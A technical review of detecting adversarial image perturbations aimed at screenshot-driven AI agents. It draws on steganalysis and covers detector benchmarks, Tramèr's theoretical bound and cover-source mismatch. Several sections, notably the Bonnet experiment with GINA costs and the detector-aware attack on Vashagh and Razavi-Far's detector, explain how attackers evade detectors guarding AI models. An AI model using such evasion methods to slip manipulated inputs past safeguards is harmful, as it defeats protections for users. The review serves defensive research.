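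The area ranged from 91.0% to 99.95% for detectors trained separately on each attack, and from 90.1% to 99.8% for a detector trained only on PGD and tested on the other four attacks. The PGD detector therefore learned something that the attacks have in common, although the area fell by as much as nine percentage points in some settings.

A detector can have a high area under the ROC curve and still miss a fair number of attacks. For PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, one version of the detector had an area of 98.7% but found only 92.9% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Without the features based on shifted, blurred or recoloured copies of the image, it found 86.6%. Those copies also account for most of the computing time, which is about 29 milliseconds per image with them and 13 without.

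The more complex detector did not always do better. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their response-profile detector with a much simpler score, the probability that CLIP assigns to its top label. On STL-10, one of the three collections, their detector was clearly better, often by 20 points or more. On Tiny-ImageNet, the simple score was better for four of the five attacks with one version of CLIP, and for two of the five with another. Its clearest advantage was on Carlini–Wagner, where it reached 99.5% and their detector reached 91.7%.

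### Comparing altered copies of a picture

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) tested models that describe pictures in words, which are closer to the models used in agents. The attacks were meant to make the model describe something not in the picture, such as a fire hydrant instead of a dog with a frisbee. The main tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255, as many attacks on agents do.

VALD makes ten copies of each picture by cropping it slightly, hiding some pixels, blurring it or compressing it. The vision model turns the original and every copy into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the picture. If the embeddings are similar enough, VALD treats the picture as ordinary and the model answers as usual. Kadvil and colleagues set this threshold so that 5% of ordinary pictures would fail the check. They needed no examples of attacks, so the method depends less on guessing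 what attackers will use.

A picture that fails goes through a slower check. The model describes the original and all ten copies, and a small language model measures how much the descriptions differ in meaning. If they differ too much, VALD flags the picture and a larger language model combines the descriptions into one, keeping the details that most of them share. A false alarm therefore adds time but doesn't block the picture.

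The researchers used 1,000 photographs and three attacks on each of three open models:

| Model | Ordinary pictures flagged | Attacked pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.0% | 99.1–99.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 4.6% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.0% | 91.2–98.7% |

Results were weakest on Qwen3-VL, the most recent of the models. Kadvil and colleagues attribute most of the missed attacks to perturbations that barely changed the description, and their data support this. For the attack that VALD missed most often on that model, repairing every picture instead of only the flagged ones raised the average similarity to the correct description from 0.704 to just 0.705.

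A picture that passes the first check takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without a defence. One that goes through the whole process takes 22.9 seconds. In a test where 95% of the pictures were ordinary, pictures took 3.8 seconds on average, and only about 57% of those flagged were attacks.

### From classifiers to agents

In most of these tests, a classifier receives one picture altered from edge to edge. An agent that works from screenshots receives a whole page, and the altered picture may cover only a few percent of it. VoteAlign's summaries describe the whole 224-by-224-pixel input. Shrinking a 1280-pixel-wide screenshot to that size would leave a 200-pixel-wide product photo only 35 pixels wide. Most of the perturbation would be lost, and the summary would mainly reflect the rest of the page. A defender would instead have to run the detector on each picture separately or build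 one for the agent's own encoder at full resolution.

The choice of encoder also matters because a perturbation computed on one model may leave little trace in another. Wan and Yang looked for traces in the same model the attacker had used to compute the perturbation, as did Vashagh and Razavi-Far. Han and colleagues' perturbations rarely changed the click of an agent built on a different family of models, so a detector built on an unrelated copy of CLIP might miss them too. The safest choice is probably a detector that uses the agent's own vision model. A company that runs its own model can build one, but a customer who rents a closed model usually can't see its internal features. Detectors such as SRNet don't need access to the agent's model because they examine only the pixels.

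Checks based on altered copies rely on the attack being fragile. One attack in the VALD tests used cropping while preparing its perturbation. A defence based on cropping alone gave no protection against it, but blurring still worked well. Attacks on agents have to survive changes of position and often compression. WebMirage, for example, still worked at least three-quarters of the time after a slight blur or JPEG compression. A detector that relied on a change in the agent's click would therefore miss most of those attacks. The embeddings might still shift enough to reveal the attacks, but the VALD tests did not include agents.

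VoteAlign's attackers knew everything about the classifier but tried only to make it mislabel images. Wan and Yang saved the resulting images and ran each detector on them, so no attacker could adjust a perturbation that the detector had caught. In a second experiment by Bonnet and colleagues, the attacker chose less conspicuous pixels to change, and SRNet found far fewer of the attacks.

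## What does an attacker give up to avoid detection?

An attacker may give up very little against a detector that never changes. In the second experiment by Bonnet and colleagues, a more careful attack fooled the image classifier as often as before, while the detection rate of SRNet, a neural network from steganalysis, fell from 93.3% to 20.7%. The change to the image had to be nearly three times as large, but people still could not see it. Retraining the detector would probably restore some of its detection rate. Attacks on agents also have to meet more requirements than attacks on classifiers, so hiding them is likely to mean giving up more.

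### Effect, distortion and detectability

A perturbation's effect on the model, its distortion of the picture and the statistical evidence it leaves can each rise or fall without the others, so a smaller change is not always harder to detect.

Suppose half of a picture is smooth, with noise of standard deviation 5, and the other half is textured, with noise of standard deviation 15. As in the earlier examples, the noise is independent and Gaussian, and the model is linear with weights of equal size. The table compares three perturbations. The relative entropy values are for a defender who knows the pattern of the changes.

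| Perturbation | Effect on the model | Root-mean-square change | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step to every value, in the direction that helps the attack | 100% | 1 step | 100% |
| 2 steps to every value in the textured half only, in the direction that helps | 100% | 1.4 steps | 40% |
| 1 step to every value, in random directions | about 0% | 1 step | 100% |

An attacker who moves the whole attack into the textured half of the image keeps its effect and removes more than half of the detectable evidence, but distorts the image more. The random changes leave as much evidence as the first attack but have no adversarial effect.

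The second attack leaves less evidence than the first, but an ideal detector that is given the pattern would still catch both. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, its separation would be 58 standard deviations for the first attack and 37 for the second. Real detectors have far less information, and the difference may matter for them.

Root-mean-square change is also only a rough guide to what people see. Raising every pixel by 2 steps produces a larger root-mean-square change than any attack in the table, but the brightening is imperceptible. It also leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged, except where values reach the top of the scale, so a detector that counts those differences would find nothing.

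### A cost for each pixel

Steganographers give every possible change to every pixel a score estimating how much it would help a detector. They then search for the set of changes with the lowest total score that still carries the message. Scores are low in foliage or woven fabric, where the next pixel is hard to predict, and high in a clear sky.

Bonnet and colleagues tried three ways of setting the penalty for changing each pixel. HILL is a rule of thumb that gives lower penalties in areas with more fine detail. MiPOD uses a statistical model and sets the penalty at the square of the change divided by the noise variance at that pixel. This is twice the relative entropy of a single changed value in the Gaussian model, so when the noise is independent, minimizing the total penalty also minimizes the total relative entropy. A change of one step has a penalty of 0.04 in a smooth area where the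 noise has a standard deviation of 5, and about 0.0044 in a textured area where it is 15. A change of three steps in the textured area therefore has the same penalty as a change of one step in the smooth area.

The third method, GINA, also lowers the penalty for moving a value in the same direction as nearby values and the other colour channels. Many detectors compare neighbouring pixels or channels, and changes in the same direction disturb those comparisons less.

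A steganographer can hide a message in almost any pixels where changes are hard to detect, but an attacker needs pixels that also affect the model, and these two requirements can conflict. In a product photo with a plain white background, nearly all the pixels where changes are hard to detect are on the product. If the product fills a third of the photo, then under the linear model, changes confined to it must be three times as large to have the same effect as changes across the whole photo. The increase could be smaller in practice if the agent's model responds more to the product than to the background.

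### The second experiment

Bonnet and colleagues used a version of PGD to attack EfficientNet-b0, a classifier of ordinary photographs. As a baseline, they rounded the resulting pixel values to whole numbers with a method that keeps the change small. They then used the steganographic costs to choose each value from either two or four nearby whole numbers, and checked that the classifier still gave a wrong answer.

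The detectors, SRNet and the colour version of the Spatial Rich Model, were the ones trained for the first experiment, again with a false-positive rate of 5%. The last column is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of attack images that SRNet missed.

| Method | Choices per value | Average distance from the original | Classifier fooled | Found by the colour rich model | Found by SRNet | Both classifier and SRNet fooled |
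|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rounding | 2 | 84 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% | 5.9% |
| HILL | 4 | 105 | 88.8% | 72.4% | 85.5% | 12.9% |
| MiPOD | 4 | 114 | 88.2% | 72% | 82.6% | 15.3% |
| GINA | 2 | 168 | 88.0% | 5.4% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| GINA | 4 | 232 | 88.2% | 3.8% | 20.7% | 69.9% |

The paper's text reports 69.9% for GINA with two choices per value, but its table yields that figure only with four choices.

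The average distance is a Euclidean distance over all 150,528 values, so an increase from 84 to 232 is a rise in the root-mean-square change from 0.22 to 0.60 steps. The energy of the change grew 7.6-fold, but both detectors found the attack far less often. A change of 0.60 steps is still small compared with the budgets of 8 or 16 steps in most attacks on agents, but the two measures are not directly comparable because a budget limits the largest change to any single value.

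Choosing textured areas accounts for little of the improvement in avoiding detection. HILL and MiPOD choose such areas, and SRNet still detected more than four-fifths of their attacks. Detection fell sharply with GINA, which coordinates its changes across neighbouring pixels and colour channels. With four choices per value, the colour rich model flagged GINA's images no more often than ordinary photographs.

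Bonnet and colleagues repeated the test on a version of the classifier trained partly on attacked images. The baseline attack succeeded less often, 71.8% of the time, and needed a larger change, but SRNet's detection rate also fell from 93.3% to 87.5%. With GINA and four choices, SRNet detected 14.2% of the attacks, so the chance of fooling both the classifier and SRNet was about 62%. Training on attacked images therefore helped the defender, but much less than its effect on the classifier alone would suggest.

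These attackers only needed the classifier to give any wrong answer on a picture they controlled completely. A seller needs one particular click, and the picture may be resized and compressed first. Changes of about half a step in fine texture would probably not survive this processing well. A seller who makes the changes stronger or smoother so they survive gives up some of the freedom that made GINA's changes hard to find.

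### Retraining the detector

The detectors in this experiment were not trained on images made with steganographic costs. An attack can escape such a detector by leaving less evidence, or by leaving a kind of evidence the detector has not learned to use. Training on new examples can correct only the second problem, because it cannot restore evidence that is missing from the image.

Bonnet and colleagues left retraining to future work. Their follow-up, *Forensics Through Stega Glasses*, also concludes that steganographic perturbations are an effective way to evade forensic detectors. Research on hidden messages is a better guide to what retraining might achieve, because steganographers have designed stego images to fool particular neural networks and then tested them against retrained ones.

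*CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (2018) trained new detectors on 150,000 cover images and matching adversarial stego images. To keep the test fair, it used different covers from those used to train the detector that the steganographer had targeted. The targeted detector was easy to fool, but the new ones detected the hidden messages better.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples*, found that stego images altered to fool one detector can become easier to detect than ordinary stego images. Changing an image enough to look innocent to that detector adds new traces, which a detector trained on similar images picks up with a low error rate. When they limited how innocent the image had to score on the first detector, their method resisted detection better than standard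 steganography. An attacker who expects the defender to retrain should therefore accept a less innocent score on the current detector.

An attacker rarely knows which detector a company uses, so it also matters whether an image designed to fool one detector fools others. *Natias* (2024) reports tests in which four other detectors examined stego images designed to fool one network. Those detectors were right 54% to 57% of the time when the message took up 0.2 bits per pixel and 69% to 70% of the time at 0.4 bits per pixel, compared with 50% for guessing. Doubling the message size therefore removed much of the protection, even though the method was designed to fool unfamiliar detectors.

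Attackers and defenders can both keep adapting. *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography* (2019) describes a repeated contest in which the steganographer chooses the stego images that are hardest for the best detector so far to catch. Each round made the hiding method more secure in practice, and the researchers prove that the process converges. Adding one batch of new attacks to a detector's training data is only one round of this contest.

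Defenders against adversarial perturbations can retrain in the same way. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) train a detector on images optimised to fool both it and the classifier, without reducing the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. To test such training, a defender has to run new attacks against the retrained detector, because a high detection rate on the old attack images may only mean that the detector has learned to recognise those images.

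### A detector under direct attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector measures how well a picture matches 70 general descriptions. When they tested it against attacks that took the detector into account, the area under the ROC curve fell substantially. The table compares these results with their main tests, in which the attacker ignored the detector.

| Image collection and attack | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker accounts for it |
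|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 99.6% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, bending the image | 99.9% | 76.9% |
| STL-10, PGD | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| STL-10, Carlini–Wagner | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| STL-10, bending the image | 99.5% | 84.1% |

The detector averaged 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10 against attacks that accounted for it. Four detectors based on distances and densities in the model's internal features did worse, averaging at most 69.3% and 75.2%.

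A detector with an area under the ROC curve of about 80% would probably miss most attacked images at a false-positive rate of 5% or lower. If the scores of ordinary and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, the area determines the detection rate at each false-positive rate. For one case without a detector-aware attacker, this approximation predicts a detection rate of 93% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured 92.9%. For areas of 79.3% and 83.8%, it predicts detection rates of about 31% and 40% at the same false-positive rate, and about 12% and 18% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

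The paper gives few details of how the attacks accounted for the detector and does not report how often they still fooled the model, so the figures don't show what the attacker gave up. A stronger attack might lower the area further, and an attack that often failed to change the model's answer would make the detector look worse than it is.

The closest large test of web agents against attackers who adapt to defences used visible pop-ups instead of altered pixels. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that these attackers reached their goals about 92% of the time on average.

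### Must a successful attack be conspicuous?

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024) use information theory in *The Great Contradiction Showdown* to argue that attackers must choose between success and stealth. They study jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce answers its developer has forbidden. Their argument starts from Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess something from incomplete information.

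Let X be the response the attacker wants, chosen from a list of N possibilities. Its entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain that choice is before anyone sees the input. Let I be the information about X that the picture and text together carry. Then

chance of failure ≥ (H(X) − I − 1) / log₂ N

Kao and colleagues illustrate this with a list of 1,730 banned words and phrases, for which log₂ N is about 10.76. If H(X) is 10 bits and the input carries 5 of those bits, the model must fail to produce the intended response at least 37% of the time.

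That follows from Fano's inequality, but the connection to stealth does not. Kao and colleagues divide a picture into two regions and calculate the entropy of each region's pixel values. They treat a large gap between the two as a sign of tampering, and claim that closing the gap minimises I. Their proof only gives an upper bound on I, and I can stay the same when that bound falls.

Closing the gap can even raise the ceiling, which depends on the sum of the two regions' entropies. Suppose one region has an entropy of 7 bits and the other 3, so the gap is 4 bits and the sum is 10. If an attacker adds detail to the plainer region until it also reaches 7 bits, the gap disappears and the sum rises to 14. The picture now has room for more information about X, even though the smaller gap makes it look less suspicious.

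The argument is even weaker for small pixel changes. A photograph can easily carry the few bits needed to choose a click without any obvious difference between its regions. If a seller always wants a click on the same product, the goal has no uncertainty, so H(X) is zero, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative, and the inequality sets no limit. The entropy of the pixel values may also barely change when an attack shifts each value by a few steps, so other detectors might still find evidence of the attack even when the gap is small.

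The paper's experiments give mixed support for the trade-off. On Google's Gemini, the HADES attack succeeded 25% of the time, and SAW, the researchers' own stealthier attack, succeeded 17% of the time. The entropy detector separated HADES images from ordinary photographs almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on SAW images. On GPT-4o, both attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. On the open model LLaVA, the average score was 39% for SAW, 36% and 37% for two other attacks, and 34% with no attack. All the SAW images contained words blended into the scene, so these results are for something quite different from an adversarial perturbation.

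Total variation distance does provide a genuine link between success and detectability, though a practical detector may be unable to use the evidence.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, the best possible detector can handle perturbations at most twice as large as those the best possible classifier can handle while still giving the right answer.

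Tramèr considers a system that either labels a picture or rejects it as an attack. The system is robust on a picture at distance e if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance e, gives either the correct label or a rejection. Anyone who has such a system can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance e/2:

1. Run the system on the picture received. If it gives a label, use that label.
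2. If it rejects the picture, search every picture within e/2 of the one received for one that the system accepts.
3. Use the label that the system gives to the accepted picture.

The attacker moved the original picture by at most e/2, so it lies inside the search area. The system accepts the original, so the search succeeds. The search may find a different picture first, but that picture is at most e/2 from the one received and so at most e from the original. The system is robust up to that distance, so any label it gives that picture is correct.

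Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, e is 16, and the attacker changes the value to 108. If the system rejects 108, the search covers 100 to 116. It will find at least 100, and every value in that range is within 16 of the original.

Error-correcting codes work similarly. If any two valid messages differ in at least three places, a receiver can detect up to two errors, or correct one by choosing the nearest valid message.

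The classifier is useless in practice because it would have to search about 10 to the power of 185,000 pictures for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a search distance of 8/255. But building it takes no more training data than the original detector. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, so a claim of very robust detection should be about as surprising as a claim of very robust classification.

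Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at e/2 can be turned into an inefficient detector robust at e, although the detector may reject some ordinary pictures that the classifier labels correctly. The factor of two appears in practice among defences with mathematical guarantees. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and an efficient detector by other researchers had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at 8/255.

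### What published detectors claimed

Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than the best ones then known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes with a Euclidean distance of up to 2.9, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That implies an inefficient classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance of 1.45, compared with 30% for the best known classifier at that distance.

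Either the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or their detectors were weaker than they appeared. Tramèr thinks the second explanation is generally more likely, because most of the designers tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already bypassed ten published detection methods in 2017.

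The same check applies to VoteAlign, which detected nearly every tested attack on CLIP at a budget of 3/255. If it detected every possible attack within that budget as reliably, there would have to be a classifier almost as accurate under attacks of 1.5/255 as CLIP is on ordinary photographs. In Tramèr's comparison, a classifier trained to resist attacks on similar photographs reached only 55% accuracy at the smaller budget of 1/255. VoteAlign's score is therefore much more believable as a measure of how well it detects the tested attacks than as a guarantee against attackers who know about it.

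None of this rules out robust detection. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so a robust classifier can presumably exist, and so can a robust detector. The theorem also doesn't limit how well a detector can do against sellers who lack access to the detector or don't try to evade it, and it doesn't cover systems that also use information from outside the picture, such as the seller's history.

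The proof also requires a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two images is never greater than the sum of their distances to any third image. The largest change to any pixel value meets this requirement, but the usual measure of a visible patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not, so the theorem doesn't apply to patches.

### Cryptographic results

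The theorem does not account for computing time. Tramèr cites artificial classification problems in which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can learn a robust classifier in a reasonable time. A fast detector could still exist for such a problem, because the theorem would only turn it into a slow classifier, which those assumptions allow.

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Greg Gluch and Shafi Goldwasser (2025) compare detection with mitigation, where the defender returns a good answer even if the input is an attack. They prove that the two are equivalent for classification when both sides have limited resources. For tasks in which a model generates one of many acceptable answers, they construct examples where mitigation is possible but detection is not. An agent's work often resembles these tasks more than classification, since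 many sequences of clicks can satisfy the same request. But the examples depend on specially built tasks and strong cryptographic assumptions, so it is unclear whether the same is true of altered product photos.

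## What happens when images come from an unfamiliar source?

A detector that is almost perfect on images like those it learned from can be no better than guessing on others. Steganalysts use the term "cover-source mismatch" for this loss of accuracy on images from cameras, software or processing unlike those in the training set. The detector may flag ordinary pictures, miss altered ones, or both. An agent that browses the web rarely has a record of a picture's history, so good results on a familiar collection may not carry over to the pictures the agent finds. However, some detectors of adversarial perturbations have kept working on images very different from their training data.

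### Noise that looks like an attack

The energy detector, which adds up the squared residual values, shows how mismatch arises. Suppose again that an ordinary photo has residual noise with a standard deviation of 5, so its average squared residual is 25. An attack that moves every value by 1 step, in directions unrelated to the noise, raises the average by 4%, to 26. But an untouched photo from a camera whose noise has a standard deviation of 5.1 has an average of 26.01.

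The table assumes photos with 150,528 values and a threshold that flags 1% of untouched photos from the first camera. In the last two rows, before any attack, software has halved the photo's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, which also halves independent noise.

| Photo | Average squared residual | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 5, untouched | 25.00 | 1% |
| Noise of 5, attacked | 26.00 | nearly 100% |
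| Noise of 5.1, untouched | 26.01 | nearly 100% |
| Noise of 2.5, untouched | 6.25 | nearly 0% |
| Noise of 2.5, attacked | 7.25 | nearly 0% |

The defender could raise the threshold until only 1% of untouched photos from the noisier camera exceed it. The detector would then catch fewer than 1% of the attacks on photos from the quieter one. Larger photos would not help, because the defender could measure the noise level more precisely but still wouldn't know what it should be without an attack. If ordinary sources differ in variance by more than an attack adds, an energy test cannot distinguish an attack from a change of source, however many pixels the photo has.

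Larger changes are harder to confuse with ordinary variation. Moving every value by 8 steps would raise the average squared residual from 25 to 89, the same as in an untouched photo with noise of about 9.4. An energy test would miss such an attack only if ordinary sources differed nearly twofold in noise, which could easily happen if some sellers use a studio and others use a phone in a dim room.

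### From the sensor to the file

A camera's sensor measures light with some random error, which depends on the sensor, the exposure and the ISO setting (how strongly the camera amplifies the signal). Development software fills in the missing colours at each pixel. It may also denoise the image, which removes much of the residual, or sharpen edges, which amplifies it. Resizing and JPEG compression alter the residual further, and may happen both before and after the upload.

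One of these steps alone can ruin a detector. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022), in *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*, developed photographs from a single camera with and without strong denoising. They hid large messages in both sets and trained a simple detector on each. The detector trained without denoising misclassified 5% of similar images and 77% of denoised ones, which is much worse than guessing. The detector trained on denoised images misclassified 0.18% of similar images and 48% of those without denoising.

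In the full experiment, Abecidan and colleagues tried three settings for each of five processing steps, which gave 243 combinations. Denoising, shrinking and sharpening after the resize had the most effect on how much a combination differed from the rest. The method for filling in missing colours had much less effect.

### The ALASKA challenges

Steganalysts first noticed the problem when detectors trained on photos from one camera did far worse on photos from another. The organisers of the 2010 BOSS competition included test photos from a camera not represented in the training set, and accuracy on those photos dropped sharply. Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, point out that these photos had also been JPEG-compressed twice, so the camera may not have been the main cause.

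*The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge* (Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas, 2019) describes a later competition modelled on the conditions a forensic investigator would face. Its photos came from 479 cameras, with ISO settings from 16 to 51,200. According to the slides *Modern Steganalysis*, the organisers randomly varied the resizing, sharpening and denoising, used JPEG qualities from 60 to 100, and hid messages by four methods. Competitors sorted 5,000 images from most to least suspicious. The organisers ranked competitors by the share of message-carrying images they missed at a false-positive rate of 5%.

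The competition's news page, ALASKA (2019), reports that a team from Binghamton beat all earlier entries by more than 10 percentage points on this measure. Deep neural networks did well in both this challenge and its successor, ALASKA#2. But a network that copes with a varied mixture it has trained on may still fail on a source missing from that mixture, so these results did not show that cover-source mismatch was largely solved. Giboulot and colleagues set out to test whether networks fail in this way.

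### The same photographs in different software

They used EfficientNet-b3, then among the best networks for steganalysis, and built each collection from 10,000 cover images and 10,000 matching stego images. They measured error as the average of the false-positive rate and the share of stego images missed, using the threshold that minimizes this average on the test images. Guessing gives an error of 50%. Because they chose a new threshold for each source, a large increase in error means that the scores themselves no longer separate cover images from stego images well.

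The table shows part of their test with an iPad Pro. The camera, ISO setting and scenes stayed the same, and only the processing differed. Each figure is the total error, calculated by adding the reported loss from mismatch to the error of a detector trained on the right source.

| Training images | Default processing | Basic processing | Light denoising | Strong denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
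| Default processing | 10.2% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 28.6% |
| Basic processing | 42.6% | 0.3% | 37.4% | 34.8% |
| Light denoising | 25.7% | 12.2% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| Strong denoising | 44.0% | 13.7% | 13.0% | 0.6% |
| Mixture of all sources | 13.6% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 1.2% |

Basic processing fills in missing colours with a simple average and applies no other steps except white balance. It also uses different software, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the colour method. The worst losses in the study reached almost 50 points. For instance, on photos from a noisy Canon camera, a detector trained on heavily sharpened images did no better than guessing when tested on heavily denoised ones, while a detector trained on heavily denoised images classified them almost perfectly.

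The effect of a mismatch depends on which camera supplied the training images. A detector trained on the nearly noiseless images of a Nikon D610 had an error of 1.6% on similar images, but 22% to 44% on photos from four other cameras. Detectors trained on those four cameras had errors of only 3% to 15% on the Nikon's photos. A detector trained only on very clean images seems to perform poorly on images with ordinary noise, much like the energy detector with its threshold set on the quieter camera.

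Changing only the ISO setting worsened detection by up to about 10 points. Changing the camera usually worsened it by more than 5 points, although different cameras also had different ISO settings. *Steganalysis into the Wild*, by Giboulot, Cogranne and Bas, describes earlier tests with older detectors, in which the sensor and ISO setting made little difference compared with development and compression. The newer network evidently did not remove the problem, and may have been more sensitive to some differences.

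The error also depends on what the images show. When Giboulot and colleagues trained the network on smooth pictures and tested it on textured ones with the same camera and processing, the error rose by about 12 points. A white mug on a white background has far less texture than a woven basket, so product photos vary in the same way.

### SADBench

Newer hiding methods use neural networks, and the traces they leave can be just as specific to one image collection. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SADBench, a benchmark with 12 hiding methods and eight detectors. Seven of the methods hide one picture inside another, and five hide text. The hidden material is hateful memes and harmful written instructions, whereas older benchmarks mostly used random bits. The cover photographs come from two collections, 7,200 from ALASKA#2 and the rest from DIV2K, a smaller collection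 of high-quality images.

The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the detection rate with the share of flagged images that really contain a message. If a test has equal numbers of cover and stego images, the formula is

F1 = 2 × detection rate / (1 + detection rate + false-positive rate)

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that flags every image scores 0.67. When the detectors were trained and tested on the same collection and hiding method, StegNet and SiaStegNet did best, averaging more than 0.98 for hidden pictures and about 0.97 for hidden text. The others were less consistent. On ALASKA#2, a detector based on the older Spatial Rich Model averaged 0.80 for hidden pictures and 0.58 for hidden text.

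Sun and colleagues then trained detectors on one photo collection and tested them on the other, without changing the hiding method. Some results got much worse and others barely changed.

| Hiding method | Detector | Training collection | Test collection | F1, same collection | F1, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS | StegNet | ALASKA#2 | DIV2K | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| HiNet | StegNet | DIV2K | ALASKA#2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
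| CLPSTNet | SiaStegNet | DIV2K | ALASKA#2 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| FNNS | StegNet | ALASKA#2 | DIV2K | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| RoSteALS | StegNet | ALASKA#2 | DIV2K | 1.00 | 0.98 |

By the formula, an F1 of 0.03 means that StegNet found only about 1.5% to 3% of the stego images, whatever its false-positive rate. It had previously found nearly all DS images. Unlike Giboulot and colleagues' measure, F1 depends on the threshold in use, so the score doesn't show whether a new threshold would have restored StegNet's performance.

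A larger change to the image did not guarantee that detection would carry over to the other collection. DS altered pixel values by a root-mean-square of roughly 6 to 8 steps. DeepMIH, another method for hiding pictures, altered them by less than 2, yet StegNet and SiaStegNet often still detected it there. A defender therefore can't assume that an attack will be detectable on every website just because its perturbation budget is large.

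Unfamiliar hiding methods caused equally severe failures. StegNet, trained on the StegFormer method, scored 0.98 on it but only 0.01 on both DS and CRoSS. CRoSS generates a new version of the picture that differs from the original by about 26 steps per value, compared with 2 for StegFormer. The detector had apparently learned StegFormer's particular traces, so it missed much larger but different ones. Some detectors did better, such as XuNet, which was trained on CRoSS and scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on four other methods. When detectors trained on hidden pictures were tested on hidden text, or the reverse, their average scores were only 0.10 to 0.30.

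Sun and colleagues tested whether hidden pictures survive being uploaded to social media. They uploaded ten DeepMIH images to each of X, Instagram and Facebook, then downloaded them. They could recover the hidden pictures from X and Instagram but not from Facebook, which compressed the images more heavily. Recovery partly improved when they trained the hiding method on simulated Facebook compression. They did not test whether detectors still worked on the downloaded images, and ten images are too few to show how a platform treats uploads in general.

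Even the near-perfect scores on matched images are a poor guide to how often a detector would interrupt an agent. A detector with an F1 of 0.99 could find 98% of stego images with no false alarms, or find all of them and also flag 2% of ordinary images.

### Adversarial detectors on food, textures and satellite images

Wan and Yang ran a similar test on detectors of adversarial perturbations. Their detector, VoteAlign, looks for attacks in the internal features of the image model CLIP. They developed it on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, then tested it and seven other detectors on three new collections of images: photographs of food, close-ups of textures, and satellite images. They kept the same attack and the same budget of 3/255.

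They tested each detector with two thresholds, both of which aimed at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. One came from ImageNet photographs, and the other from 3,000 ordinary images from the new collection. On the satellite images, the results were:

| Detector | Ordinary images flagged, ImageNet threshold | Attacks found, ImageNet threshold | Ordinary images flagged, satellite threshold | Attacks found, satellite threshold |
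|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLID | 56.95% | 84.2% | 0.20% | 28.7% |
| ResidualDiag | 34.90% | 93.1% | 0.30% | 31.7% |
| ResidualMSE | 33.00% | 91.1% | 0.25% | 26.7% |
| Defend-CLIP | 0.00% | 8.9% | 0.45% | 52.5% |
| Feature Squeezing | 0.45% | 38.6% | 0.15% | 34.7% |
| CSR | 0.05% | 89.1% | 0.20% | 97.0% |
| TTP | 0.05% | 99.0% | 0.05% | 99.0% |
| VoteAlign | 0.00% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 100.0% |

GeoLID flagged more than half of the ordinary satellite images. The new threshold almost eliminated these false alarms, but the detector then missed most attacks. Many ordinary satellite images scored as high as attacked ones, and no threshold can fix that overlap. ResidualDiag and ResidualMSE, two simpler detectors that Wan and Yang included for comparison, had the same problem. With the new threshold, they found just 1% of attacks on the texture images.

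Defend-CLIP had the opposite problem, because its ImageNet threshold was too high for satellite images. With the new threshold, it detected about six times as many attacks but also raised a few more false alarms. Recalibrating it for the food photographs raised its detection rate from 35% to 89%. Recalibration can therefore help a great deal if the scores have only shifted, but a defender needs some attacked images from the new source to check this.

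VoteAlign found every successful attack in all three collections without a new threshold, and its highest false-positive rate was 0.25%, on textures. TTP did almost as well. So mismatch isn't inevitable. CLIP's internal features alone don't explain the difference, because GeoLID uses them too. VoteAlign's much larger training set may have helped.

The samples were small. The satellite percentages correspond to about 101 successful attacks, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 97%. With no false alarms among 2,000 ordinary satellite images, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.15%. The test also changed only the images, and the SADBench results suggest that detection could be harder when the kind of attack is new too.

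### Training on a mixture

The simplest remedy for mismatch is to train on as many sources as possible. In Giboulot and colleagues' tests, training on a mixture of 10,000 images kept the loss to 6 points or less on every source, a large improvement on losses of 30 or 40 points. This shows that one network can learn many sources at once, but the mixture contained every source in the test, so the tests didn't measure how well the network would do on a new one.

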